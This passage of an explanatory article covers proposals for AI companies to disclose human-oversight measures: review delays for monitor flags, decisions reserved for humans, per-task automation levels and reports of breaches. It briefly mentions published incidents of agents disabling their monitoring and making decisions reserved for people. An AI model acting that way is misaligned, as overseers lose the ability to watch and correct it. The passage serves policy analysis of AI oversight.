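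Governments could use the same measure to tell when a company's reviewers are overwhelmed. At Anthropic's usual rate of 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks to review. Anthropic could presumably assign more staff, but nobody outside the company knows how many or how quickly.

A company can measure delay only for problems that someone has noticed, so one with poor monitors might have a short average delay. A company could also shorten its average by letting agents close flags without a person involved, so Pistillo and colleagues suggest counting those cases separately. OpenAI has published times for individual incidents, and Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, but both companies disclose this voluntarily.

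### Decisions that companies keep for people

A *non-delegable decision* is one that a company commits to leaving to humans, however capable its AI agents become. The proposed list includes approving large training runs, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and shutting agents down. Publishing such a list would show which decisions a company reserves for humans and make it harder for the company to change the list quietly.

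Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have made such a commitment in full. People at both companies make the decisions on the list today, but either company could change this practice under pressure. In a document filed for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic said it was considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but it did not say which decisions.

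A list also can't show that the people who sign off actually make the decisions. Automation bias affects executives as well as engineers, and a chief scientist who approves every training run her AI agents propose has kept only formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how such people respond to deliberately flawed proposals, which is a good test of whether they catch obvious mistakes. It is harder to plant a flaw in a proposal about which line of research to pursue for the next six months, because competent people may disagree about the answer.

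AI can also come to direct one part of a company's research while the company-wide figure stays low. If agents ran every step of one research project in twenty and people led the other nineteen, the company could truthfully report that agents led only 5 per cent of its work, even if that one project was designing the next model. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report automation levels for each type of task, flag any line of research that AI leads throughout, and disclose how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking. Anthropic publishes only company-wide shares. A California state agency recommended in November 2026 that the law require reporting of this kind.

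Finally, companies would describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. These reports would show whether the limits hold in practice, and would be most useful if they included near misses. They can't include breaches that nobody detected, so a company that looked harder for breaches would seem to have a worse record. OpenAI already publishes some reports of misbehaviour by its agents, including agents that disabled their monitoring. But without a published list of reserved decisions, outsiders can't tell which of those incidents involved a decision that the company had promised to leave to people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose specific information about the handoff.
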